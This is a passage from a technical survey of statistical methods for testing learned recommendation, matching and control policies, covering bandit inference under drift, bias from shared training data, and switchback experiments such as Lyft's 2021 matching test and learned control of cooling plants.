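where precision measures how well one could know a version's whole-week average if that version had served every user so far. If the days arrive in order, precision grows slowly at first because no amount of Monday traffic can reveal what will happen on Saturday.

In a simulated week with 100 users a day, the deconfounded algorithm chose a nearly optimal version at the end and lost less during the week than equal allocation did. Ordinary Thompson sampling did not collect enough information to choose well. Neither did a method that adjusted for the day but always picked the version with the highest plausible average.

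The algorithm needs a realistic starting assumption about how much the versions' relative performance can vary from day to day, and its model assumes that the recorded conditions explain all of the drift. The guarantee covers only the choice of a good version. A losing version may get very little traffic, so a shop that wants to know *how much* its learned policy helped may still get a wide interval.

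### Inference one batch at a time

Bandit data can make the usual confidence intervals unreliable even without drift. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020), in *Inference for Batched Bandits*, prove that when two versions are equally good, the pooled difference between their averages doesn't follow a normal distribution, even in very large samples. One version looks better in the first batch by chance, that result sets the next split, and the split never stabilizes. The usual 95% intervals then miss the true difference more than 5% of the time. They also do so when the difference is small relative to the noise, as it usually is in tests of incremental changes.

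Their solution treats each batch as a small A/B test, because the split is fixed before the batch begins. With T batches of n users each, the test statistic is

Z = (1/√T) × Σₜ √[n₁(t)n₀(t) / (nσ²)] × difference in batch t,

where n₁(t) and n₀(t) are the group sizes and σ² is the variance of individual outcomes, which analysts can estimate separately for each batch. For the two-week example, Z = (3.1 + 6.9)/√2, or about 7.1, in favour of the learned policy. A value above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level.

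Drift that shifts both versions' results equally from one batch to the next cancels out of this statistic. In simulations with 25 users per batch and a drifting baseline, the method kept false positives at the intended rate. When nothing drifted, it was slightly less likely than the best alternative to detect a real effect. For the theory to hold, the bandit must give each version a minimum share of traffic, though that share can shrink as batches get larger. If the gap between versions changes, a single Z is hard to interpret, but analysts can still calculate intervals for the gap in every batch.

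### Keeping some of the assignment random

Xiong and colleagues point out that if outcomes can drift in any way at all, equal allocation is the best possible design for finding the version with the highest average. A bandit can do better only when the drift is milder than that. Liang and Bojinov (2024), in *An Experimental Design for Anytime-Valid Causal Inference on Multi-Armed Bandits*, propose a compromise called the mixture adaptive design. Any bandit can run inside it. For two versions, the probability of assigning the learned policy to user t is

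p(t) = δ(t) × ½ + [1 − δ(t)] × bandit's probability.

A coin toss assigns a fraction δ(t) of users, and the bandit assigns the rest. The inverse-probability formula from the ramp-up example, applied user by user, gives the estimated effect.

The coin tosses can become rarer, but δ(t) must shrink more slowly than 1/t^¼, or a few users with very large weights could dominate the estimate. If the shop sets δ(t) = 1/t^0.24, about 11% of users still get a coin toss after 10,000 users, so even a version the bandit no longer chooses receives 5.5% of the traffic. After a million users, that version receives 1.8%.

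The resulting intervals remain valid under drift because Liang and Bojinov make no assumption about how outcomes change over time. They treat what each user would do under each policy as fixed but unknown, so the only randomness is in the assignment, and the shop knows the assignment probabilities. The intervals also remain valid if the shop checks them continuously and stops the test whenever it likes. These are large-sample guarantees, and they require that users don't affect one another.

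The price in lost outcomes is easy to calculate. Compared with the bandit alone, the expected loss per user is

δ(t) × (bandit's average outcome − average outcome under a coin toss).

Suppose the bandit sends every visitor to the learned policy, which converts 12.0% of them, compared with 11.5% for the baseline. Assigning visitors to the two policies by coin toss would convert 11.75% on average. If δ is 11%, meaning that a coin toss assigns 11% of visitors, the shop loses about 27 orders per 100,000 visitors compared with leaving every assignment to the bandit.

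In simulations with 10,000 users, the mixture design's intervals had the intended coverage, but those from plain Thompson sampling did not when the versions differed. Many of the Thompson sampling intervals never excluded zero. The true differences in those simulations were 20 and 60 percentage points, far larger than the half-point effects that a shop is likely to see. Small effects need many more users under any design. When effects are small, Liang and Bojinov suggest starting with a constant rate of coin tosses and gradually shifting assignment to the bandit.

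### The cost of knowing the current effect

The mixture design estimates the average effect over everyone in the test so far. A shop deciding what to do next may care more about the effect *now*. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, work out how much an experimenter must sacrifice to keep that estimate precise. Let T be the number of users and w the required width of the confidence intervals. For two versions whose averages can drift at a limited rate, the smallest achievable worst-case loss grows like

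T^(2/3) + w^(−3) × log(1/w).

The first term is the usual loss from learning which version to use while conditions change. The second is the extra loss from measuring the current effect. A width of w requires roughly 1/w² recent users for each version. Drift makes those results out of date, so the experimenter must replace them about 1/w times during the test. Halving the width therefore increases the loss from measurement about eightfold, or somewhat more once the logarithm is included, compared with fourfold if there were no drift.

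This loss remains even if one version is always better. A bandit designed only to maximize sales could stop using the baseline for good, but then nobody would know how large the learned policy's current advantage was. Sahu and Wells's algorithm divides the test into blocks. In each block, it first assigns the same number of users to every version, then uses a bandit to allocate the rest. Its loss matches the theoretical minimum up to logarithmic factors, provided the experimenter knows how fast outcomes can drift.

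A reanalysis of HeartSteps, a six-week trial of phone prompts to encourage walking, shows that an overall average can mislead even when the traffic split does not change. The trial randomised the prompts with a constant probability. Over the whole trial, a prompt raised the number of steps in the next half-hour by roughly 14%, but the fitted effect was about 66% at the start and fell to zero by around day 27.

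Sahu and Wells then ran simulations based on the same data, estimating the current effect from windows of different lengths. The 95% intervals contained the true effect 94.6% of the time with one day of data, 94.0% with seven days, and 86.1% with 14 days. Coverage fell at 14 days because the extra observations narrowed the intervals but biased the estimates toward an effect that had already faded.

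## Tests in which both policies learn from the same data

Random assignment with a constant traffic split removes drift from an A/B test, but the two policies can still affect each other if they keep training while the test runs. Suppose the shop tests two learned policies, A and B, that update every night:

1. A picks the offers for half of the day's visitors, and B picks them for the other half.
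2. The website records every visit in one shared log.
3. Overnight, each policy retrains on the whole log, including the visits that the other one served.
4. The next day, each policy picks offers using data from both groups.

After a few rounds, neither A nor B is the policy it would have become if it had served everyone. Brennan, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias. Random assignment can't prevent this error because it balances the visitors in the two groups but doesn't separate the training data.

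Let Y(z, d) be the average outcome when policy z serves visitors after training on data d. The effect of using A instead of B is

Y(A, data from A serving everyone) − Y(B, data from B serving everyone),

but the test measures

Y(A, mixed data) − Y(B, mixed data).

Both terms are wrong, and more visitors won't fix either of them. The error comes only from each policy training on data the other produced. A policy's influence on its own later training belongs in the policy effect, because it would continue after launch.

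Jeunen (2023), in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models*, points out that besides training data, policies can share behavioural features, such as numerical summaries of users and items that the company updates throughout the test. Two policies can affect each other through these features even if neither retrains.

### Comparisons with a fixed rule

The shop's baseline is a fixed rule that doesn't train, so the learned policy's data can't change the baseline's offers, and the baseline group's conversion rate is what the baseline would have achieved alone. This holds only if the rule uses no shared statistics. "Show the most popular products first" is also a fixed rule, but its popularity counts include purchases by the learned policy's group. If the learned policy finds a new product that sells well, the rule soon starts showing it too, and the measured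 gap shrinks.

The learned policy's result can be wrong even when the baseline's is right, because the learned policy trains on data from the baseline's traffic. Suppose new customers convert at 5% with the discount and 4% with free delivery, but the learned policy estimates 3% for the discount after a few unlucky days at the start. Alone, it would show every new customer free delivery, collect no more data on the discount and never correct the estimate. In the test, the baseline keeps showing new customers the discount, and the learned policy soon corrects its estimate using the shared log. The test therefore overstates how well the learned policy would have performed without the baseline.

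The test can also understate the learned policy's gain. The baseline never offers the discount to returning customers, so all the evidence about that combination comes from the learned policy's group. With 10% of the traffic, the policy gets about a tenth of the evidence it would get after launch.

Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, argue that tests with a small treatment group usually understate a new policy for this kind of reason. At the gaming platform Roblox, tests of changes to the ranking formula found small gains before launch and consistently larger ones afterwards. A new thumbnail format had no significant effect in tests before either of its two launches, but later analyses found an improvement both times. Zheng and Zhao don't report the sizes of these gains or explain how the later analyses excluded drift. Some of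 the thumbnail gain may also have come from creators redesigning their images to suit the format, which is unrelated to shared training data.

A comparison with a fixed rule avoids symbiosis bias entirely if the rule uses no shared statistics and the learned policy doesn't update during the test. The test then measures the policy only as it stood on the first day.

### A model of the error

Brennan and colleagues write the outcome for user i as

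Yᵢ = β(zᵢ) + δ(zᵢ)M + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ γ(zᵢ, zⱼ).

Here zᵢ is 1 if user i gets the new policy and 0 otherwise, and β is each policy's basic performance. M is the number of items available to recommend, and δ is the benefit of each additional item. The weight wᵢⱼ measures how much user j's data help in serving user i, and is large if they have similar tastes. γ(a, b) is how much policy a benefits from data collected under policy b.

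Let W be the total of these weights for an average user, leaving out the user's own data. With an even split, the biases are approximately:

| Design | What it changes | Bias in the estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing: both policies train on all data | W × [γ(0,0) − γ(1,1) + γ(1,0) − γ(0,1)] / 2 |
| Clustered | Users with similar tastes get the same policy | The same, counting only links between users in different clusters |
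| Data-separated | Each policy trains only on its own group's data | W × [γ(0,0) − γ(1,1)] / 2 |
| User-and-item-separated | Each group also sees only its own half of the items | W × [γ(0,0) − γ(1,1)] / 2 + M × [δ(0) − δ(1)] / 2 |

If both policies train and data from either one help both equally, the bias of the ordinary test is W(g₀ − g₁), where g₁ is the benefit of the new policy's data and g₀ is the benefit of the old policy's data. The test therefore understates whichever policy produces the more useful data. Separating the data only halves this bias, because each policy then learns from half as much data as it would after launch, and the one with the more useful data loses more. Clustering reduces the bias more than separation does if less than half of the total weight W connects users in different clusters.

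With a fixed baseline, γ(0,0) and γ(0,1) are zero, because the baseline gains nothing from any data. Let W be 1, and suppose the learned policy gains 0.4 points of conversion from a full supply of its own data but only 0.2 from the same amount of the baseline's. If it also has a basic advantage of 0.1 points, its true effect is 0.5. The designs then give:

- ordinary test: 0.1 + (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.40 points
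- data-separated test: 0.1 + 0.4/2 = 0.30 points
- clustered test with 30% of the weight between clusters: 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.47 points.

Here, separating the data gives twice the error of the ordinary test. When the baseline is fixed, separation helps in this model only if the baseline's data harm the learned policy or are more than twice as useful to it as its own data.

The shop can't sensibly split its items because it has only two offers, but a video site can. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) describes a live test of this kind, in which the new system reserved places for recent and little-watched items. In an ordinary test, any item it made popular would have become popular in the control group too. The researchers therefore randomised items as well as users, and put all of a provider's items in the same group. They also gave each group equal shares of users and items, for example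 5% of each, because 5% of users exploring the whole catalogue would barely change it. Within three months, about 50% more items reached each of several high levels of positive interactions with the new system.

The same researchers removed random parts of the catalogue for some users over four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell roughly in proportion to the reduction in items that found an audience. This result is the evidence for the δM term, though the researchers warn that the relationship may be linear only within a limited range.

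### Simulated recommenders and a test by country

The model above describes a settled state, so Brennan and colleagues also simulated the learning process over time. In each of 100 periods, ten more of 1,000 items became available to 100 users, so some items always had little data. Recommendations were random for the first ten periods. After that, the researchers compared four algorithms in pairs: one that recommended at random, one that always knew what each user would like best, and two that learned from similar items or similar users. They measured how often users chose to consume an item.

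Ordinary tests were usually biased, and in the worst cases they exaggerated an algorithm's consumption rate almost tenfold. In many comparisons, the error shrank as the algorithm's share of users grew, as one would expect if the algorithm had been benefiting from the other one's exploration. All three alternative designs reduced the bias in the main comparison. Separating users and items reduced it most. Clustering reduced it least, but did not introduce an opposite error caused by lack of data.

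This ranking doesn't always hold. When users' tastes fell into very distinct groups, separating users and items gave the most biased estimate for one of the learning algorithms. Clustering also gave wider confidence intervals. With N users in C equal clusters, the standard error can be up to √(N/C) times as large as without clustering, because outcomes for users in the same cluster may rise and fall together.

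The field evidence comes from a 25% test on a large global recommender, in which the treatment promoted recently published content. The company assigned whole countries to treatment or control because people mostly watch the same things as others in their country. Brennan and colleagues measured how much each country's viewing had overlapped with that of the treated countries before the test. Control countries with more overlap engaged more with new content once the test began, even though their own algorithm had not changed. This is probably because data on new content from viewers in treated countries led the shared system to recommend it to similar viewers elsewhere.

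Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that this analysis, which compares countries before and during the test, isn't rigorous causal evidence. Countries with similar tastes might have moved towards new content together anyway. The correlation was close to zero in treated countries, which counts somewhat against a shared trend, though the promotion itself could have hidden one there. The comparison also can't measure how much the leak distorted the final estimate. Brennan and colleagues note that the theory leaves out differences between users in how much they benefit from data.

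### When the wrong policy wins

A shop may tolerate an error in the size of an effect if the test still picks the right policy. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, work out when the test does so. Both policies in their model are bandits that choose among the same options. At each of T steps, each policy serves one user, and both policies then receive the results for both users. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option.

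One policy is greedy, which means that it always picks the option with the highest average so far. The other sometimes tries options that look worse, at a rate that falls over time. Their expected regrets grow as follows:

| | Running alone | Sharing data in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy policy | Like T | Stays below a constant |
| Exploring policy | Like log T | Like log T |

When the greedy policy runs alone, it sometimes settles permanently on an inferior option, as in the example of the shop's mistaken 3% estimate. In the test, it also learns from the exploring policy's data on the better option, while only the exploring policy loses reward by trying the worse ones. The greedy policy therefore scores higher in the test, even though it would do much worse if each policy ran alone. The true gap grows in proportion to the number of users, T, while the measured gap has the opposite sign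 and grows like log T. Going from 10,000 users to 1 million multiplies the true gap by 100 and the measured gap by only 1.5.

Chance variation in total sales grows like √T, which is also faster than log T. A long test could therefore look like a tie, even though launching the greedy policy would on average lose sales at a steady rate.

The other policy doesn't need a sophisticated exploration strategy, because Li and colleagues' proof requires only that it choose the best option at least on the order of log T times. If the discount is best for new customers, the shop's fixed baseline supplies far more data than that.

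Jeunen found a similar reversal in a simulation with 11 items and 2 million rounds. Greedy methods did much better than Thompson sampling, which explores, when all methods learned from shared data, but Thompson sampling came first when each method learned only from its own data.

In a shared test, the estimated difference between the policies still has the correct sign when the worse policy is worse because it explores too much. A policy that keeps showing random offers to a tenth of its visitors loses those sales however much data it has. Li and colleagues prove this for two common families of exploring algorithms, in which a setting α between 0 and 1 controls the amount of exploration. Regret grows like log T when α is 0 and like Tᵅ otherwise. Of two such policies with different settings, the one with the larger α does worse both alone and in a shared test.

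A policy may also be weak because it starts from bad assumptions. In simulations of Thompson sampling, the policy with the more accurate starting assumptions still won when the two policies shared data, but single tests picked it less reliably than without sharing. The researchers suggest that sharing data narrowed the gap by correcting the other policy's mistaken assumptions faster.

These results assume that every user responds to an option in the same way and that responses don't change over time. Personalisation would probably weaken the effect. In the extreme case of a separate model for each customer, other customers' data would hardly matter.

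### Looking for a reversal during ramp-up

A shop rarely knows in advance whether a policy explores too little. Li and colleagues propose using the ramp-up to find out. As the apparently better policy gets more traffic, the average outcome across *all* users should improve. If it gets worse, the policy may have been relying on data from the one it is replacing. Formally, they raise a warning when

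sign(measured advantage of B over A at a 50% share) ≠ sign(overall average at share p′ − overall average at share p),

where p′ is a larger share for B than p.

In their simulation, the greedy policy looked better than the exploring one at every traffic split. Total regret rose sharply only when the greedy policy had about 96% of the traffic. A shop that raised the greedy policy's share from 10% to 50% and then to 100% would see that rise only after launch. The simulation had 200 users, so a 4% share put about eight of them on the exploring policy. In a larger test, regret might not rise sharply until the greedy policy had an even larger share, because a small share of users on the exploring policy would still supply plenty of data.

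Drift is a bigger problem for this check because the overall averages at p and p′ come from different weeks. A seasonal fall in conversion can trigger a false warning, and a rise can hide a real reversal. The shop could run the two traffic splits at the same time in different regions, but each region would need its own training data.

*Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a more general check, which LinkedIn uses to screen its marketplace experiments. It tests whether users whose assignment stayed the same from one stage to the next had larger changes in outcomes when more of the people connected to them had switched. A change that affects everyone equally won't produce this pattern. However, if everyone's data go into one model, all users may be about equally exposed to the other policy, and the check would have little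 chance of detecting interference. It would need a measure of how much one user's data affect the policy's choices for another, like the overlap in viewing between countries.

### Separating or reweighting the data

Companies have practical reasons to keep sharing data between policies. A single log is simpler to maintain because separate logs require their own counts, models and storage for every test. Jeunen adds that a company may care more about improving its results than about measuring each improvement accurately.

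If a company does separate the data, unequal groups create another bias, because a new policy with 5% of the traffic has far less to learn from than a control with 95%. Brennan and colleagues describe a remedy in which 5% of users get the new policy, another 5% form the control group, and the rest stay outside the comparison. Each policy then learns from the same amount of data, but much less than it would have after launch.

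Si (2024), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, proposes keeping all the data and changing their weights. A separate model estimates e(x), the probability that a record with characteristics x, including the item shown, came from the new policy's group. If that group has a share p of the traffic, each record gets two weights:

weight for training the new policy = e(x)/p

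weight for training the old policy = [1 − e(x)]/(1 − p).

Suppose the shop splits 200 returning customers evenly. The baseline shows free delivery to all 100 of its customers, and the learned policy shows it to 60 and the discount to 40. Of the 160 free-delivery records, 37.5% came from the learned policy, so each gets a weight of 0.375/0.5 = 0.75 when that policy trains. Every discount record came from the learned policy, so each gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2. The weighted totals are 120 and 80, which restores the learned policy's 60:40 mix while still using the baseline's records. Si proves that these weights have the lowest variance of any weights that restore the right mix. However, the shop still has only 40 customers' reactions to the discount.

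Si tested the method on a simulated video platform with 1.28 million users. The two policies ranked videos by predicted viewing time and predicted chance of finishing, and differed only in the importance they gave to finishing. One outcome was the share of short videos shown. The table gives errors in the estimated difference, averaged over 100 simulated tests:

| Training data | Average error, 50% on new policy | Standard deviation between tests | Average error, 20% on new policy | False positives with identical policies |
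|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1.8 points | 0.2 | 1.7 points | 4% |
| Separated | −0.3 points | 1.5 | −1.9 points | 94% |
| Weighted | 0.2 points | 0.4 | 0.2 points | 45% |

Weighting nearly eliminated the bias at both splits. Separation did well on average with an even split, but when the new policy had a 20% share, the error was as large as with sharing. Separation also made the recommendations slightly worse. At the 20% share, the new policy scored about 0.5% lower on its own ranking formula than it would have with everyone on that policy.

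The false-positive rates come from A/A tests, so they should be about 5%. Separated training had a far higher rate because the usual confidence interval accounts for chance differences between users but not for variation between separate learning runs. Weighted training had the same problem to a lesser degree. Its false-positive rates on the other two outcomes, viewing time and finishing rate, were 9% and 11%.

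*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) tested a compromise between sharing all data and fully separating it, in live advertising auctions at the company Dable. The method keeps a record from the rival policy only if the policy in training would have made a similar choice. One filter compares the ads and another compares the bids, which matter because a company gets no data from an auction it loses. In simulation, keeping only the records where both policies chose the same ad, roughly 20% of the rival's data, produced a model closer to one trained without a rival than either sharing or full separation did.

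In the live test, a reference model first served all the traffic for two days and trained only on its own results. The team then collected mixed data for two days and compared five frozen models for three days. The aim was to match the reference model, so a lower cost per click didn't count as a success. In local currency, the cost per click was 19.58 for the reference model, 9.73 for the model trained on shared data, 10.74 for the one trained on separated data, and 20.02 for one with a filter on bids.

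These intervals all overlap, and the test covered one advertiser, so it is weak evidence for the filter. Drift could also explain part of the gap, because the reference model learned from the first two days and the others learned from later data. The models could therefore have differed even if sharing data had caused no bias.

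## Switching a whole market between policies

Two policies can also affect each other through resources their users share. Suppose 100 people request a ride in an hour when 80 drivers are free, and each driver can take one rider. The company assigns half the riders to the baseline and half to a learned policy that claims drivers faster. The learned policy finds drivers for 45 of its 50 riders, which leaves 35 drivers for the baseline's 50. In the A/B test, the learned policy therefore serves 90% of its riders and the baseline serves 70%. But launching the learned policy for everyone would not increase the total number of riders served, because there would still be only 80 drivers.

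Splitting riders between policies can also make the gain look too small. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes a learned policy at Lyft that was supposed to spread drivers better across each city. If Lyft had given it to half of the riders, the other half would have benefited from the better spread too, and the measured difference would probably have understated the policy's effect.

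Roads and buildings raise the same problem. A navigation app that sends half its users down a side road also reduces traffic on the main road for the other half, and an office block has only one cooling plant, which can't follow two policies at once. Missault, Masoero and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation*, describe a less obvious case from online retail. A new product name may change where a search engine ranks the product, but a test that shows the new name to half the shop's users won't capture that effect reliably.

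A switchback moves the whole market between policies over successive blocks of time. Because everyone is on the same policy at any given moment, users on different policies can't compete with each other. But the comparison is again between different times, so the schedule has to account for drift.

### Random order and the number of blocks

The simplest estimator is

estimate = average outcome in learned-policy blocks − average outcome in baseline blocks.

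If a coin toss chooses the policy for each block, drift favours neither policy on average. Strict alternation does not guarantee this. Hu (2026), in *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks*, gives the example of a ride-hailing platform that switches policies every hour. Because a day has an even number of hours, the same policy runs from 8 to 9 every morning, and the analyst can mistake the effect of rush hour for an effect of the policy, however many weeks the test runs.

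When a coin toss decides which policy runs in each block, precision depends mainly on the number of blocks. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) describes a fare experiment with 20,000 ride requests in 20 blocks of 1,000. That gives only 20 random assignments, and all the requests in a block share the same weather and traffic jams.

This limitation is serious because the effects are small. *Designing Time Series Experiments in A/B Testing with Transformer Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that new policies for dispatching drivers typically improve results by 0.5 to 2%, and that companies often have only a few weeks to test them. Suppose a city's daily rides have a standard deviation of 5% after the analyst removes the weekly pattern. The company would then need about 780 one-day blocks, or more than two years, to have an 80% chance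 of detecting a 1% gain. Running the test in fifty cities could shorten it to 16 days if their daily swings were unrelated.

Shorter blocks would also give more assignments, but they make carryover worse. When the policy changes, the drivers are still where the old policy left them. Suppose conditions move towards their new normal quickly at first and then more slowly, with 63% of the change complete after one hour and 95% after three. If the policies simply alternate, the results are:

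| Block length | Blocks per week | Share of true effect measured, all hours | Share measured without first three hours | Hours per week left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 168 | 8% | – | 0 |
| 4 hours | 42 | 52% | 94% | 42 |
| 6 hours | 28 | 67% | 97% | 84 |
| 12 hours | 14 | 83% | 99% | 126 |
| 24 hours | 7 | 92% | over 99% | 147 |

One-hour blocks are too short for carryover from the previous policy to fade, so the estimate misses almost the whole effect. Discarding the first hours after each switch removes most of the bias but loses a lot of data when blocks are short. With 24-hour blocks, carryover is minimal, but one rainy Saturday or one large concert can determine the result.

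### Lyft's test in 2021

Lyft started work on its learned matching policy in early 2020, as the pandemic cut demand for rides. Every few seconds, the company's software gathers the waiting riders and available drivers and chooses the set of matches with the highest total value. The learned policy changed how the software calculated that value. It used constantly updated estimates of how much a driver could expect to earn over the next few hours from each place and time. Leaving aside cancellations and a discount for later earnings,

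value of a match = fare + expected earnings from the destination − expected earnings from the current location.

A $15 trip is worth only $5 if it leaves the driver somewhere with $10 less in expected earnings. The old algorithm gave less weight to these future earnings.

In 2021, Lyft switched the learned policy on and off for a month everywhere it operated. Azagirre and colleagues illustrate the schedule using a simplified version with one-hour blocks over two weeks. A random draw decides which policy runs in the first hour of each pair, and the other runs in the second. In the second week, each hour gets the policy it did not have in the first week. Each region has its own draws. The analysts discard data from just before and after each switch, then compare the average outcomes under the two policies.

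This mirrored schedule suited a market that was still recovering. Demand was climbing back to its pre-pandemic level over about two years, the supply of drivers did not always keep pace, and the recovery differed from place to place. Stimulus payments, new variants and fuel prices caused further shocks. Suppose a city would have had 1,000 rides from 8 to 9 on the first Monday and 800 from 9 to 10 under the old algorithm, and that the recovery adds 100 to both hours by the following Monday. The learned policy adds 20 rides an hour:

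| | First Monday | Second Monday |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 a.m. | 1,000 (baseline) | 1,120 (learned policy) |
| 9–10 a.m. | 820 (learned policy) | 900 (baseline) |

The learned policy averages 970 rides and the baseline 950, so the difference is 20, which is correct. Each policy ran once in each hour and once in each week, so the morning peak and the week's growth cancel out. If Lyft had used the baseline in the first week and the learned policy in the second, the difference would have been 120.

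An uneven recovery doesn't cancel exactly. If demand from 9 to 10 grows by only 40 rides, the schedule above gives an estimate of 50, and the opposite draw would have given −10. The two average to 20, so the uneven growth adds noise but no bias, and the noise shrinks as the number of pairs and regions grows. Separate draws for each region also help with national events, because when a stimulus payment arrives, some regions are on the learned policy and others on the baseline.

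But one-hour blocks were too short for this policy. It could move drivers only by giving them rides, so even if it correctly estimated that drivers were valuable in the city centre, it had to wait for passengers who wanted to go there. Most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch to the learned policy. The team concluded that it needed blocks of more than four hours, which was unusually long for Lyft. Longer blocks meant fewer blocks each week, so every new version of the policy took much longer to test.

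The learned policy caused a 13% drop in the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver. The share of requests that riders cancelled fell by 3%, and the share of completed rides with a five-star rating rose by 1%. These are relative changes, so if 5% of requests had gone unserved under the old algorithm, about 4.4% would under the learned policy. Lyft tested large, dense markets separately from smaller ones, and the policy did better than the old algorithm in both. The company launched it everywhere in late 2021.

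Lyft's estimate of more than $30 million in extra revenue a year is less certain, because Lyft used internal models to convert the test results into an annual total. Matching matters more when drivers are scarce, as they were during much of the recovery. A long pickup keeps a driver busy without a passenger, which makes drivers scarcer and the next pickup longer. A policy that prevents this by shortening pickups could be worth less in a year with plenty of drivers.

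Some effects take longer to appear than any block lasts. If better matches lead drivers to stay with Lyft for another year, those drivers are also available while the baseline is running, so the comparison misses the benefit. The same goes for riders who come back next month because they got a car this time. The test may therefore have understated the long-run effect, even if the scarcity of drivers inflated the estimate.

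### Learned control of cooling plants

Carryover can be physical. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes experiments in which DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane Technologies used a learned policy to cool two working facilities, with energy savings of about 13% and 9%. Rawat says the first site was a mixed-use commercial building and the second was a university campus.

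The learned policy recommends setpoints, which are targets for the existing controllers to maintain. It rules out actions that it predicts would break a comfort or safety limit, then usually picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use. If no action is safe, it returns control to the building's ordinary rules.

Because a plant can follow only one policy at a time, a comparison within one building has to use different hours or days, and the weather will differ between them. A regression can adjust for this:

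energy(d) = α + β × outdoor temperature(d) + γ × occupancy(d) + τ × learned(d) + error(d).

Here learned(d) is 1 on days when the learned policy is running and 0 otherwise, and τ is its effect. Suppose the baseline's days average 26°C outdoors and use 10,000 kilowatt-hours, while the learned policy's days average 24°C and use 8,280. The raw saving is 17%. If each extra degree adds 400 kilowatt-hours to the baseline's use, the baseline would have used 9,200 on the cooler days, so the learned policy saves 920, or 10%. The analyst should not adjust for indoor temperature, because the policy affects it, but should check it separately, since any policy can save energy by letting the offices get hot.

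The hours in which the learned policy hands back control have to count toward its results. They are probably the hardest hours for the plant, and the policy would still need the fallback after launch. Counting them as baseline hours would overstate the saving.

Buildings also store heat. If the learned policy lets a building warm up before a switch, it might save 100 kilowatt-hours that the baseline then has to use to cool the building back down. The comparison would show a difference of 200 kilowatt-hours even though the total had not changed. Discarding the hours after the switch would remove the baseline's extra 100 but leave the learned policy's apparent saving, so the blocks also have to be long enough to make that saving unimportant.

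Results from two sites are good evidence that learned control can save energy in a real building, but they provide little evidence of how much a typical building would save. Rawat makes a similar point, describing the results as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

### How long the last policy lingers

Choosing a block length by trial and error is expensive. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, derive the best schedule from assumptions about carryover. The main ones are:

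- The outcome now doesn't depend on which policy will run later. A rider who turns down a fare because the company has announced a lower one for the next hour would violate this.
- The outcome now depends on the current policy and those of the previous m periods, but on nothing earlier.
- Outcomes stay within known limits.

The estimator uses only "clean" periods, in which the same policy has been running for at least m periods already:

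estimate = (1/n) × [Σ Y(t)/p₁(t) over clean learned-policy periods − Σ Y(t)/p₀(t) over clean baseline periods].

Here n is the number of periods after the first m, and p₁(t) and p₀(t) are the probabilities that the schedule makes period t clean under each policy. This is the inverse-probability weighting used for changing traffic splits, applied to stretches of time instead of users.

Bojinov and colleagues look for the schedule with the smallest worst-case error. Except near the start and end of the test, that schedule chooses the policy by a fair coin toss every m periods, where m is how long carryover lasts. After a switch, carryover from the previous policy can affect the whole block. But half of the tosses repeat the previous policy, and the block after a repeat has no carryover from the other policy. If carryover lasts three hours, the company tosses a coin every three hours and can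 use about half of the data. Lyft's schedule forced a switch within every pair of blocks, so it had fewer repeats and a greater need for long blocks.

Hu explains that the worst case for this schedule is an outcome that the policy doesn't affect and that stays at its highest or lowest possible value throughout. One policy gets more clean periods than the other by chance, and the estimator multiplies that imbalance by the size of the outcome. A city with 10,000 rides an hour therefore gets a noisier estimate than one with 100, even if the hourly number of rides is constant in both. Subtracting a forecast made before the test, such as the usual number of rides for that hour of the week, removes much of this noise.

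A schedule designed for the worst case may not be the best one for an actual business. Missault and colleagues point out that with a small sample, giving both policies equal time often produces less variation than assigning them by independent coin tosses. The larger difficulty is choosing m. If it is too short, the old policy still affects periods treated as clean, and if it is too long, the test discards good data.

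### Testing for carryover

Liu and Zhong test whether carryover lasts longer than the chosen m periods. They group the blocks into consecutive, numbered sections, drop the first m periods of every even-numbered section, and check whether outcomes in the rest of that section depend on the policy that ran at the end of the previous one. If carryover ends within m periods, that earlier policy does not affect those outcomes.

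To check whether an apparent link between earlier coin tosses and outcomes is due to chance, analysts redraw those tosses many times, keep the outcomes as they were, and recalculate the link each time. If the original link is stronger than 95% of the recalculated ones, carryover probably lasts longer than m. This kind of randomisation test works even with few blocks and strong drift because it relies only on the coin tosses, not on a model of the market.

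The analyst starts with the shortest plausible duration and tries longer ones until the test no longer detects a link. If the test detects one at one and two hours but not at three, the analyst can conclude that carryover lasts more than two hours. Three hours may still be too short, since the test may have had too little data to detect a weaker link. Liu and Zhong also warn against using the same data both to choose m and to test the policy. The company should fix m in advance, perhaps after an earlier experiment.

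They use similar reasoning to test whether the policy has any effect. They keep only the sections in which a single policy ran throughout, drop the first m periods of each, and randomly reassign a policy to each section. In their fare experiment, pairing the 20 blocks gives ten sections, of which about five will have the same fare throughout. Five sections allow only 32 assignments, so a two-sided test can't give a p-value below 2/32, or about 6%, however large the effect. If carryover lasts for only 200 requests, as in their example, the company can avoid this limit by treating each 1,000-request block as its own section.

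### Counting what happens next

Carryover may fade gradually instead of ending after m periods. Johari and colleagues assume only that the influence of a past assignment shrinks by at least a constant factor each period, while everything else about the market may change over time. Their "truncated policy gradient" estimator works when a coin toss assigns each user or each block. It credits an assignment with the outcome at that moment and with the next k outcomes as well:

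estimate = (1/T) × Σ 2s(t) × [Y(t) + Y(t + 1) + … + Y(t + k)],

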